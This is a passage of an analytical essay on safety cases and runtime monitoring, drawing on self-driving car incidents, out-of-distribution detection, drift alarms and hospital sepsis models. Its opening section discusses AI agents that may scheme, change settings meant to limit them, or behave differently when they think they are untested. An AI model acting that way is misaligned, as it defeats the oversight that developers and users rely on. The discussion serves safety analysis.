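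Assumptions about operating conditions are no more secure. Unlike a car, which can't change the boundaries of the area it drives in, an agent can change the settings that are meant to limit it. If the model might be scheming, engineers also can't exclude deliberate attacks from the analysis, because the attacker may be part of the system.

On this view, more testing won't help until somebody works out what the tests should cover. Until then, a developer would have to delay the most capable systems or confine them to settings where the boundary is clear, such as a single computer that has no network connection and whose files are erased by staff after each task. Many commercially useful agents need far more access than that.

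One possible answer is that engineers already assess systems that rely on people, who also improvise. A hospital, for example, can have a safety case without a theory of what a nurse is. But its engineers can draw on long experience of how nurses behave, and on nurses' training and professional discipline. Nobody has comparable experience with a new model, so the comparison supports gradual, restricted use more than wide release.

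### The reply from York

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. In safety cases for frontier AI, developers tend to argue only that they looked for dangerous behaviour before release and didn't find enough to worry about.

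Feakins and colleagues also object that, in a template Goemans and colleagues published in 2024, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. They think these arguments may matter more for more capable systems, since a powerful and poorly understood model needs a more careful organisation around it.

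Their own example starts with two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The weapons analysis begins with the training data, which are so large that developers cannot remove all the dangerous information in them. Training with human feedback reduces the risk but is imperfect, so the developers add a technique that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as more flattery of users.

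This is a good answer to the complaint that safety work begins too late, which Leveson also makes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. A case that begins with hazards is close to what she wants, though the people writing it must still look hard for evidence against it. The reply to Greenblatt is less successful. Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism repeats an old debate about "paper safety", in which documents merely confirm what a company has already decided. A safety case that collects evidence throughout development would overlap with his risk report. But if the risk owner works for a company that will release the model regardless, starting earlier doesn't remove the pressure to find the remaining risk acceptable.

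A longer process does not supply the missing evidence either. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These rates were measured in tests, so they apply to deployment only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested. Even if the true rate were just under 1%, it would be several times Greenblatt's limit unless other safeguards reduced the risk further.

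They do least to answer Long's objection. They write that safety management always begins with "scoping the system and its context", a step he says nobody knows how to carry out for highly capable AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), York's broader proposal, takes a whole-system approach. This guards against drawing the system boundary too narrowly, but the wider engineers draw it, the more they have to answer for things they can't control.

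## Can the assumptions be listed in advance?

Long's difficulty with AI agents is that nobody can say in advance what the system will include. Car makers already have a less extreme form of this problem. An engineer can't check an assumption, or attach a trigger to it, until somebody has thought of it, so people who want to settle assumptions before release need a nearly complete list. Those who rely on monitoring or operating records can work with a less complete list, because a rising miss rate can alert a team to a problem it never imagined, and an operating record includes every crash, whatever caused it.

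Road incidents are the best public evidence of how complete lists of assumptions are, because companies have to explain serious incidents to regulators. Companies rarely publish the lists, so outsiders usually have to infer from a car's design what its engineers anticipated. For example, a routine for handling dark traffic lights shows that someone expected the car to encounter them.

### Uber and Cruise

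On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, completed its inquiry in twenty months and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

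The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software's classification of her shifted between vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. With 1.2 seconds left, it classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely. The NTSB said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in KPBS, 2019).

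Uber's system was safe only if people crossed at crosswalks, and apparently nobody had recorded this as a condition. Writing it down might have exposed the problem, because few reviewers would accept "Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks". Uber had clearly made another assumption on purpose, that the operator would watch the road, but police concluded that she was watching a television programme before the crash.

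Cruise's accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was different because its engineers had planned for collisions. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise recalled its cars that November, it explained that they were designed to respond to a collision by either staying where they were or clearing the lane. This design assumed that the software could determine which response was safe. The assumption failed because the software classified the impact as a side collision and didn't detect the person underneath.

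### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses also began with a sensible rule that the software applied at the wrong moment. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

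The rule about priority vehicles already existed and had not caused this behaviour before. The failed assumption was that better predictions would not change the rule's effects around school buses. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether an engineer had written this assumption down. It would have been easy to miss, since a change to the predictions can affect every rule that uses them.

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of a Waymo car that came out of a side street and turned around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off. Waymo had already found a case of this behaviour through its own monitoring, and its engineers traced the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

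Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

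Waymo's engineers clearly expected that a car might be unsure about a school bus. They gave it a way to get help and relied on that help being right. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after it (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

### The power cut, the flood and the roadworks

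Waymo also relied on remote help when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and that waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

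Suppose, as an invented example, that cars ask for help at one dark signal in ten and that each answer takes 30 seconds. The 7,000 crossings then produce 700 requests, or almost six hours of work, which one person could easily do over a month. If all the requests arrive within an hour, they need six people working full time, and cars wait at junctions until someone answers. The checks were safe as long as requests came one at a time, as they did with a small fleet, but that assumption failed when a large fleet met a citywide blackout. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move one car before they could free another, which is hard if they deal with each car separately.

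On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and still drove in. The fault affected 3,791 vehicles, and the recall covers software going back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The assumption that slowing down was enough may therefore have been wrong for four years before the incident revealed the problem.

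The same month, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. New software in June was meant to correct both faults and slow the car whenever it might be in roadworks.

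But more cars entered a closure on Highway 101 that autumn. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then filed another recall for closed lanes, although it did not yet have a remedy. It filed a separate recall the same day, after a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, and had a collision (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

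After the June recall, Koopman questioned how Waymo validates quick fixes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Every fix also adds a new assumption to the safety case, that the engineers have found the whole cause, and a team in a hurry is unlikely to list it separately.

### Missing, or stated but wrong

The table sorts the failed assumptions by whether the design made some provision for them, which is the closest public evidence of whether anyone had written them down.

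| Assumption that failed | Provided for? | What revealed the failure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross at crosswalks (Uber) | Apparently not | A fatal crash | Safety improvements, which Uber mentioned in November 2019 |
| The car can tell when to stay put after a collision (Cruise) | Yes | A serious injury | New software, in a recall about five weeks later |
| New predictions don't upset the rule about priority vehicles (Waymo) | Apparently not | Waymo's monitoring, about a week after wide release | New software in every car, eight weeks after the first known event |
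| Remote assistants answer correctly (Waymo) | Yes | One of several incidents that Austin's schools reported | The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026 |
| Requests for help don't arrive all at once (Waymo) | Apparently not | The power cut itself | More information for cars about outages, announced three days later |
| Slowing down is enough at flood water (Waymo) | Yes | One empty car | Narrower operating conditions, the same day |
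| The car recognises and avoids closed freeway lanes (Waymo) | Yes | Cars in roadworks | Restrictions within weeks, new software after about two months, then further recurrences |
| An officer directing traffic stays in view (Waymo) | Apparently not | A collision | New software by 6 November 2026 |

The sorting is partly guesswork. An engineer at Waymo may have warned about simultaneous requests in an unpublished document, and a provision in the design doesn't prove that anyone stated the assumption behind it.

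Even so, everything in the table is familiar. Any driver could name jaywalkers, school buses, power cuts, floods and roadworks, and the designs already contained a response to most of them. This supports the view that assumptions can be settled early, at least for the situations a car will meet. But the omissions mostly concerned how parts of the system affect each other, such as a new prediction method and an old rule, or hundreds of cars and one team of assistants. No list of road conditions would have included these interactions.

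Half of the assumptions in the table failed even though the design provided for them, so a fuller list would not have helped. Waymo's engineers knew about floods, but they needed to test or monitor the car's response to find out whether slowing down for deep water is safe.

### How car makers write the list

Engineers might do better if they had an agreed way to write down operating conditions. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people for about an hour each on how their organisations define the setting in which an automated driving system must work. Seven worked for parts suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four for car makers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish transport authority. Four of the interviewees then formed a focus group, and the study reports the problems that most of the group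 confirmed.

None of the 13 was entirely sure what it meant to define the "context" of an automated driving system. Two thought the context was the same as the operational design domain, while most saw the domain as one way of representing the context. They also disagreed about the order of work. One described starting with what the system is for, exploring where it would be used, and deriving the domain from the result. Another started with the domain, kept only the uses that fitted it, and gradually widened the domain.

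Teams often made assumptions about the context without recording them as assumptions, so later developers couldn't distinguish them from facts. A typical unrecorded assumption was that some measured quantity changes linearly. Other assumptions were recorded but too vague to check, such as "good weather conditions". The people who wrote the software often had no part in defining the context, and when they discovered during development that it had changed, they often had no way to report this back.

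The interviewees also did not know of a standard way to decide that a domain was complete. Some teams therefore started with a very narrow domain and widened it in small steps. This takes longer, but it is similar to what advocates of settling assumptions early recommend.

The study is small, most of the interviews took place at one supplier, and the focus group consisted of people who had already given their views. It can't show how common these habits are, and practice may have improved since 2022. But it found that some assumptions were missing because the process had no place for what engineers already knew, not because the road is unpredictable.

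### Methods for finding what is missing

Abrecht and colleagues say that better documentation can't produce a complete list of assumptions. They point out that engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signs and traffic, but a camera also responds to light, colour and texture, whose combinations are practically infinite. They advise engineers to specify what they can and to collect data on real roads in varied conditions, so that the data include details nobody thought to specify.

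ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards in systems that are working as designed, takes a similar position. It divides scenarios into known and unknown. Developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and must monitor the fleet for new risks. Since nobody has listed the unknown scenarios, the evidence about their risk has to come from elsewhere, such as long drives on ordinary roads that turn up few surprises.

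Hazard analysis, such as Leveson's STPA, starts from possible harms. For Waymo's cars, asking when it is dangerous to move off leads quickly to the case of a school bus with its stop arm out, and asking what happens if the remote assistant answers late leads towards the backlog in San Francisco. These questions are much easier to think of in hindsight. An analysis that produces thousands of dangerous combinations may include the right one without showing that it deserves attention.

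A second approach starts from the finished argument. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, for example, examine each element for what could defeat it in operation. Bloomfield and colleagues call such challenges "defeaters" and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that the detector misses pedestrians in fog. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the absence of fog from the detector's tests. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim, which partly remedies the confirmation bias that worries Leveson.

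Bloomfield and colleagues' template for hazard analysis includes the claim that the analysis has identified all relevant scenarios. The GSN standard's example treats almost the same statement as an assumption. In the template it is a claim, so somebody has to defend it. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops where staff from the British defence ministry and its laboratory Dstl, along with outside experts from the United States and Germany, looked for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. But the templates are generic, so there is no fleet whose later incidents could show what the workshops overlooked.

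Engineers can also give a language model the claims in a safety case and ask it for reasons why each might fail. To test how well this works, they could give the model only documents from before an incident and check whether it identifies the assumption that later failed. The model must also have been trained before the incident, since a newer one may have learned about it in training. This test would be more informative than counting how many of an expert team's challenges the model reproduces, because that count gives no credit for finding assumptions that all the experts missed, which are the omissions that matter. The results should also include the number of useless challenges, since someone has to read them all.

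Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and safety teams could borrow it. Suppose one team lists 40 assumptions and another, working separately, lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it found half of everything, there are 60 assumptions in total. Together the teams have 50, so about 10 are missing. In general the estimate is

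total ≈ (first list × second list) / number on both

The overlap between teams' lists gives a reliable estimate of how many assumptions are missing only if the teams are independent and every assumption is equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Engineers with the same training overlook the same things, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. It is best read as a minimum, and if even that is large, the list isn't ready.

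### What would settle the question

Incidents show that particular assumptions failed, but not how good the lists were overall, because assumptions that held leave no report. If a company missed four assumptions that later caused trouble, the recalls would look the same whether it had correctly identified ten others or a thousand, though only the longer list would be superb engineering work. Waymo dominates the recent cases partly because it runs a large driverless fleet and has to report defects, and its crash record is still much better than that of human drivers. An incident also exposes only the assumptions that mattered that day, so the flood fault could have gone unnoticed for a fifth year if April had been dry.

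For a fair test of whether assumptions can be listed in advance, each company would have to publish its list at release or deposit a dated copy with a regulator. After each incident, outside reviewers would decide whether the failed assumption was on the list. They would have to reject vague entries such as "other road users behave reasonably", which would cover almost anything. A workable rule is to count an entry only if the company had stated what observation would contradict it.

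The test would also need more cases than recalls provide. If 15 out of 30 failed assumptions were missing from the lists, the 95% range for the true share would run from about 32% to 68%. Companies would therefore have to include minor events, counting repeated events with the same cause once, and report which listed assumptions they had checked and found to hold. If most failed assumptions turned out to be on the lists, developers should focus on testing and monitoring the assumptions they have already listed. If most were missing, a longer analysis before release would be worthwhile only if companies using a particular method had clearly fewer omissions than the rest.

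## Can a broken assumption be detected in time?

Monitoring an assumption prevents harm only if it reveals a failure while there is still time to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a framework for robots and similar machines in which developers state a signal, a threshold, a response and a deadline for every assumption they monitor. The deadline is easy to forget, but in the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the danger too late for the car to brake safely.

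The time available to detect a broken assumption depends on what has gone wrong. A car that meets something new to its detector, such as a horse on a motorway, has a few images and a second or two in which to recognise the problem and slow down. If a detector starts to miss 0.37% of pedestrians instead of 0.19%, the change shows only in an average over many cases, and somebody has to find out which of them the detector got wrong. Identifying an unfamiliar input therefore requires different methods from identifying a fall in average performance.

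### How detectors score unfamiliarity

Developers have many familiar examples in the training data but no representative sample of unfamiliar ones, so they score each familiar example and choose a threshold that most of them pass. In use, the system rejects any input that fails the threshold. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection, and the methods differ mainly in the score. The table describes some methods used in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), with a mistake each method could make.

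| Score | When the system rejects an image | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Even the most likely label has a low probability | Rejects a blurred but ordinary stop sign |
| Distance from known classes | The network's internal values lie far from the average for every class, allowing for normal spread | Rejects a sign with snow on top that the network reads correctly |
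| Box around known values | The internal values fall outside the smallest boxes that hold those of the training images | Accepts a new object that lands in an empty part of a box |
| Image statistics | Brightness, colour saturation, detail or the amount of edges is extreme | Accepts an electric scooter in good light |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to detecting unfamiliar inputs with scores based on a classifier's uncertainty or its internal values. Uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the labels a model already has. A model may be unsure how to label a familiar sight, such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle, yet confidently label an unfamiliar scooter rider as a pedestrian. Scores based on internal values can measure an image's distance from the training data, but an image can be far away in ways that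 don't matter. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't fix this, since the scores still measure something other than unfamiliarity.

### What theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that it is impossible in general to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. An algorithm learns the task, in their sense, if its detector gets as close as one likes to the best one available as the number of examples grows. One obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. But they also proved that learning can be impossible without any overlap, under fairly mild conditions.

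Suppose that none of the images in a finite set shows snow. Snow may be a normal part of use that the photographers happened to miss, or it may be something the detector should reject. The images are the same either way, so they can't show whether the detector should accept snow. Adding images of snow would still leave the same question about hail.

Detection becomes learnable when more is known, for instance that unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

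Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, although they extend one of the impossibility results. They show that if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, an algorithm can succeed given enough examples, but it may be impossible to say beforehand how many. To set an upper limit, a developer must also know that the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size. A safety case needs that limit, because without it the developer can't say when to stop collecting images.

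They suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on standard benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties. A developer who cites a benchmark score is then assuming that data from the road have those properties too. Kläs and colleagues point out that such scores can be used to compare detectors but don't give the absolute detection rate that a safety argument needs.

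### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many of a network's errors, because networks also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using their knowledge of which data set each image came from. They tested it on 27 collections of unfamiliar images, with two networks for each. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images showed known objects under changed conditions, or when someone had altered them to fool the network.

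The opposite mistake, rejecting inputs the network would have classified correctly, reduces availability. In one of their examples, brighter images reduced a network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%. A system that rejected all of these images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

Guérin and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers. Developers can measure this on any labelled test set, and it changes which monitor looks best. But the theoretical problem remains, because a monitor that catches most errors on a test set with fog and blur may catch few of the errors that snow causes.

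Dario and colleagues apply the idea to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They place three monitors in a row. One checks the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain, another checks the image statistics, and the last compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. Fog added to an image doesn't change the position data, so one of the other two monitors has to detect it. The position check can use simple rules that engineers can verify, but it also revealed that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the stated domain.

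Each monitor is scored by the dangerous images it rejects, the dangerous images it lets through, and the safe images it rejects. All three are necessary because a monitor that rejected every image would catch every error, but the aircraft could never use the system.

Another landing system has a more specific check. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that looks inside the network for the features its answer normally depends on, and discards the answer if they are absent. This is meant to catch an image that looks ordinary and gets a confident answer for no good reason. (With general-purpose models, developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

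### Learned safety monitors

Researchers at York go a step further and train a second network to predict when the first will do badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out seven steps, with a classifier for German speed limit signs as the example:

1. List what could degrade the images. The example uses haze and blur.
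2. Add these in graded amounts to ordinary images. Five levels of each give 25 combinations, which turn 4,110 images into 102,750.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each combination. Without any haze or blur it is 98%.
4. Label each combination by what the car should do. At 70% accuracy or more it drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person. The example had 15, 7 and 3 combinations in these bands.
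5. Put 80% of the images into a training set and the rest into a test set.
6. Train the monitor to tell from an image which band it belongs to.
7. Test the monitor.

The monitor assigned 92% of the images to the right band. It needs no labels once in use and classifies each image as it arrives, so it is fast enough for a moving car.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would score about 60%, since 15 of the 25 combinations are in that band. The team also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph would have ended up in both the training and test sets, a kind of leakage that Abrecht and colleagues warn against. The figure also weights all mistakes equally, although driving normally when the car should stop is much worse than stopping when it could drive normally.

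The main limitation is that the test used the same haze and blur as the training, so it can't show how the monitor would respond to a cause that nobody listed in step 1. Vardal and colleagues call their experiments initial and say that real conditions are more complex. They also worry that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that gives too many false warnings.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated parking system that instead uses measurements of conditions such as fog, light and speed to calculate how far to trust its object detector. The resulting score is easier to explain than a second network's output, but it too depends on someone having anticipated the relevant conditions.

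### An alarm for falling performance

None of these monitors measures how often the system is actually wrong in use. That requires labels, and a rule for deciding when errors have become too common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a rule that ignores harmless changes. A team raises an alarm after *t* labelled cases if

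*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

*U* is an upper bound on the model's original error rate, which the team calculates from labelled cases before release. *L*ₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate in use so far. The tolerance, ε, is the increase the team will accept. If *U* is 4.5% and ε is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the team can be confident that the average error rate in use is above 9.5%.

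The lower bound has to hold at all times at once, as the one used by Podkopaev and Ramdas does. An ordinary 95% bound is right 95% of the time for a single look at the data, but false alarms add up when a team keeps looking, as they did with the two-week windows for missed pedestrians. If *U* and *L*ₜ each have a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system.

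The guarantee holds even if conditions keep changing, as long as the cases are independent. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only shifting the digits consistently caused an alarm, although to a person it looks like the least harmful distortion. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did enough damage to cause an alarm. A monitor that reacted to any unfamiliar image would have sounded the alarm for all of these distortions.

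However, the rule is slow in some situations. In the simulation, with 1,000 labelled cases before release, *U* was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, an increase of 6 points could therefore last forever without an alarm.

The average error rate in use also includes the good results from before the change. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 12%. The average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 7%, by which time the model has made 1,000 extra errors. To react faster, a team can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test detects a change, but this gives a much weaker guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the guarantee is only that false alarms come at least 20 steps apart on average. To guarantee an average of 100,000 steps, the team would have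 to limit each test's chance of a false alarm to 0.001%, which makes detection slower again.

### What the labels cost

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows how many labels a bound like *U* needs. With *n* labelled cases and 97.5% confidence, the true error rate is above the measured one by at most

√(ln(1/0.025) / 2*n*)

For 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, but the whole allowance for the pedestrian detector was 0.2 points. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would require about 460,000 labelled cases. At a minute each, labelling them would take one person about four years.

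Hoeffding's inequality is this demanding because it allows for the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. Results from a model that is nearly always right vary much less, and bounds that take account of this are tighter. Podkopaev and Ramdas used such bounds to get a margin of 2.5 points from 1,000 cases. The number of cases needed falls far more when errors are rare. If a detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians, an exact calculation gives a margin of 0.2 points from about 4,000 labelled pedestrians, about eight of whom the detector would miss.

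Collecting four thousand labelled pedestrians is feasible, but that is only enough to check one average once. A bound that holds at all times needs more. A single average can also hide a serious failure in one situation, so *CUBICS* divides the operational design domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and keeps a separate record for each combination. Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations, so reaching the same precision in each takes about 32,000 labelled pedestrians, and the record for the rarest combination will take longest to fill. The labels are also hard to obtain, because finding the pedestrians a detector missed requires somebody to search the images in which it reported nobody.

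### Monitoring with few labels or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error. Its estimates are poor, so it only flags cases where the error is probably large. An alarm goes off when the share of flagged cases rises too far above its level before release.

The false alarm guarantee then depends on the assumption that the second model doesn't flag good predictions more often in use than before release. Amoukou and colleagues find only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, though they don't say that it always holds exactly. A team can't check the assumption in use without labels, which the method was supposed to replace.

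In tests with artificial changes to four data sets, the method caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule gave figures of 67% and 41%. Other tests used natural changes, with models that predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's data from 2014 and applied to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing harmful has changed, since the method missed about half of the harmful changes in the census tests.

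A method that monitors only a model's inputs can't detect some changes. When a better treatment makes a hospital's model predict too many deaths, the inputs look exactly as they did before, so a second model that monitors them can't detect the error.

A few labels remove this blind spot. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a helper model labels most of the cases and people's labels are used to correct it. Suppose the helper's labels give an error rate of 4% on a large batch. On a small batch that people have also labelled, the helper's labels give 3.5% and the true figure is 5%. The helper is 1.5 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the large batch is 5.5%. The correction is right on average and the false alarm guarantee holds however bad the helper is, so a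 bad helper only delays the alarm.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. An image classifier's error rate passed the limit at step 600 as its images gradually became noisier. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, which used only the labelled cases, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the monitored period. Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 onwards. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

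The helper therefore shortened the delay by about 20% for the images and 12% for the language model. A more capable helper did better, and with the best one the alarm for the language model came at about step 450. These reductions are useful, but the delays are still long. The classifier processed more than 2,500 images between passing its limit and the alarm. Zhang and colleagues also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing only a lower chance would lengthen the delay.

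### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have faced these problems with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provides the model, which repeatedly scores each patient's risk. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders published a large study of its accuracy.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with patients' outcomes in past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over about ten months, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of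 the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

At the alert threshold studied, the model identified only a third of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. It would still have produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

A failure this large can be detected from a small number of cases. The hospital had about eight cases of sepsis a day. Suppose it had required the model to catch at least half of them, and had checked the first 100. If the model had caught 33, Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative, would put the true rate below 47% with 97.5% confidence. The hospital could have collected those cases in about two weeks, and most of the remaining delay would have been the time it took to review the records. But the hospital had no routine for checking the model. Such routines are apparently still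 rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Checking a model's accuracy gets harder once doctors act on its alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would go into septic shock without early treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases. The records show shock in only 10 of the flagged patients, so the model seems to have been right 10% of the time when it was right 40% of the time. A monitor that relies on these records would raise a false alarm because the alerts had helped doctors prevent shock. If the doctors later stopped trusting the alerts, more of the flagged patients would go into shock,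 and the model would appear to improve.

Doctors' actions also affect the model's inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) retested the Epic model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Based on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 62% of the time. When they excluded scores from after doctors had recognised the problem, this fell to 47%, which is no better than guessing. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered tests for infection can look accurate in the records but gives the doctor no new information.

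Counting only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because these are mostly the patients to whom the model gave low scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Machine Learning (ML)-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions*, show that a monitor can still be valid if it measures performance among patients with similar characteristics and one of two assumptions holds. Either the recorded characteristics account for everything that links the decision to treat with the outcome, or the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. The second assumption is doubtful when monitoring matters most, while staff are still getting used to a model, because their trust in it tends to change during that period.

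A hospital could avoid both assumptions by hiding the alerts for a small random share of patients and comparing the outcomes. This measures whether the alerts help, which is what the safety case should claim. Hiding alerts is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the model works, but much harder once it is known to work, because a patient may die without the alert. The hospital could also run the model in shadow mode, where it produces scores that nobody sees. This prevents the model from influencing the records, though doctors will still treat patients for other reasons.

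### How to test the monitors

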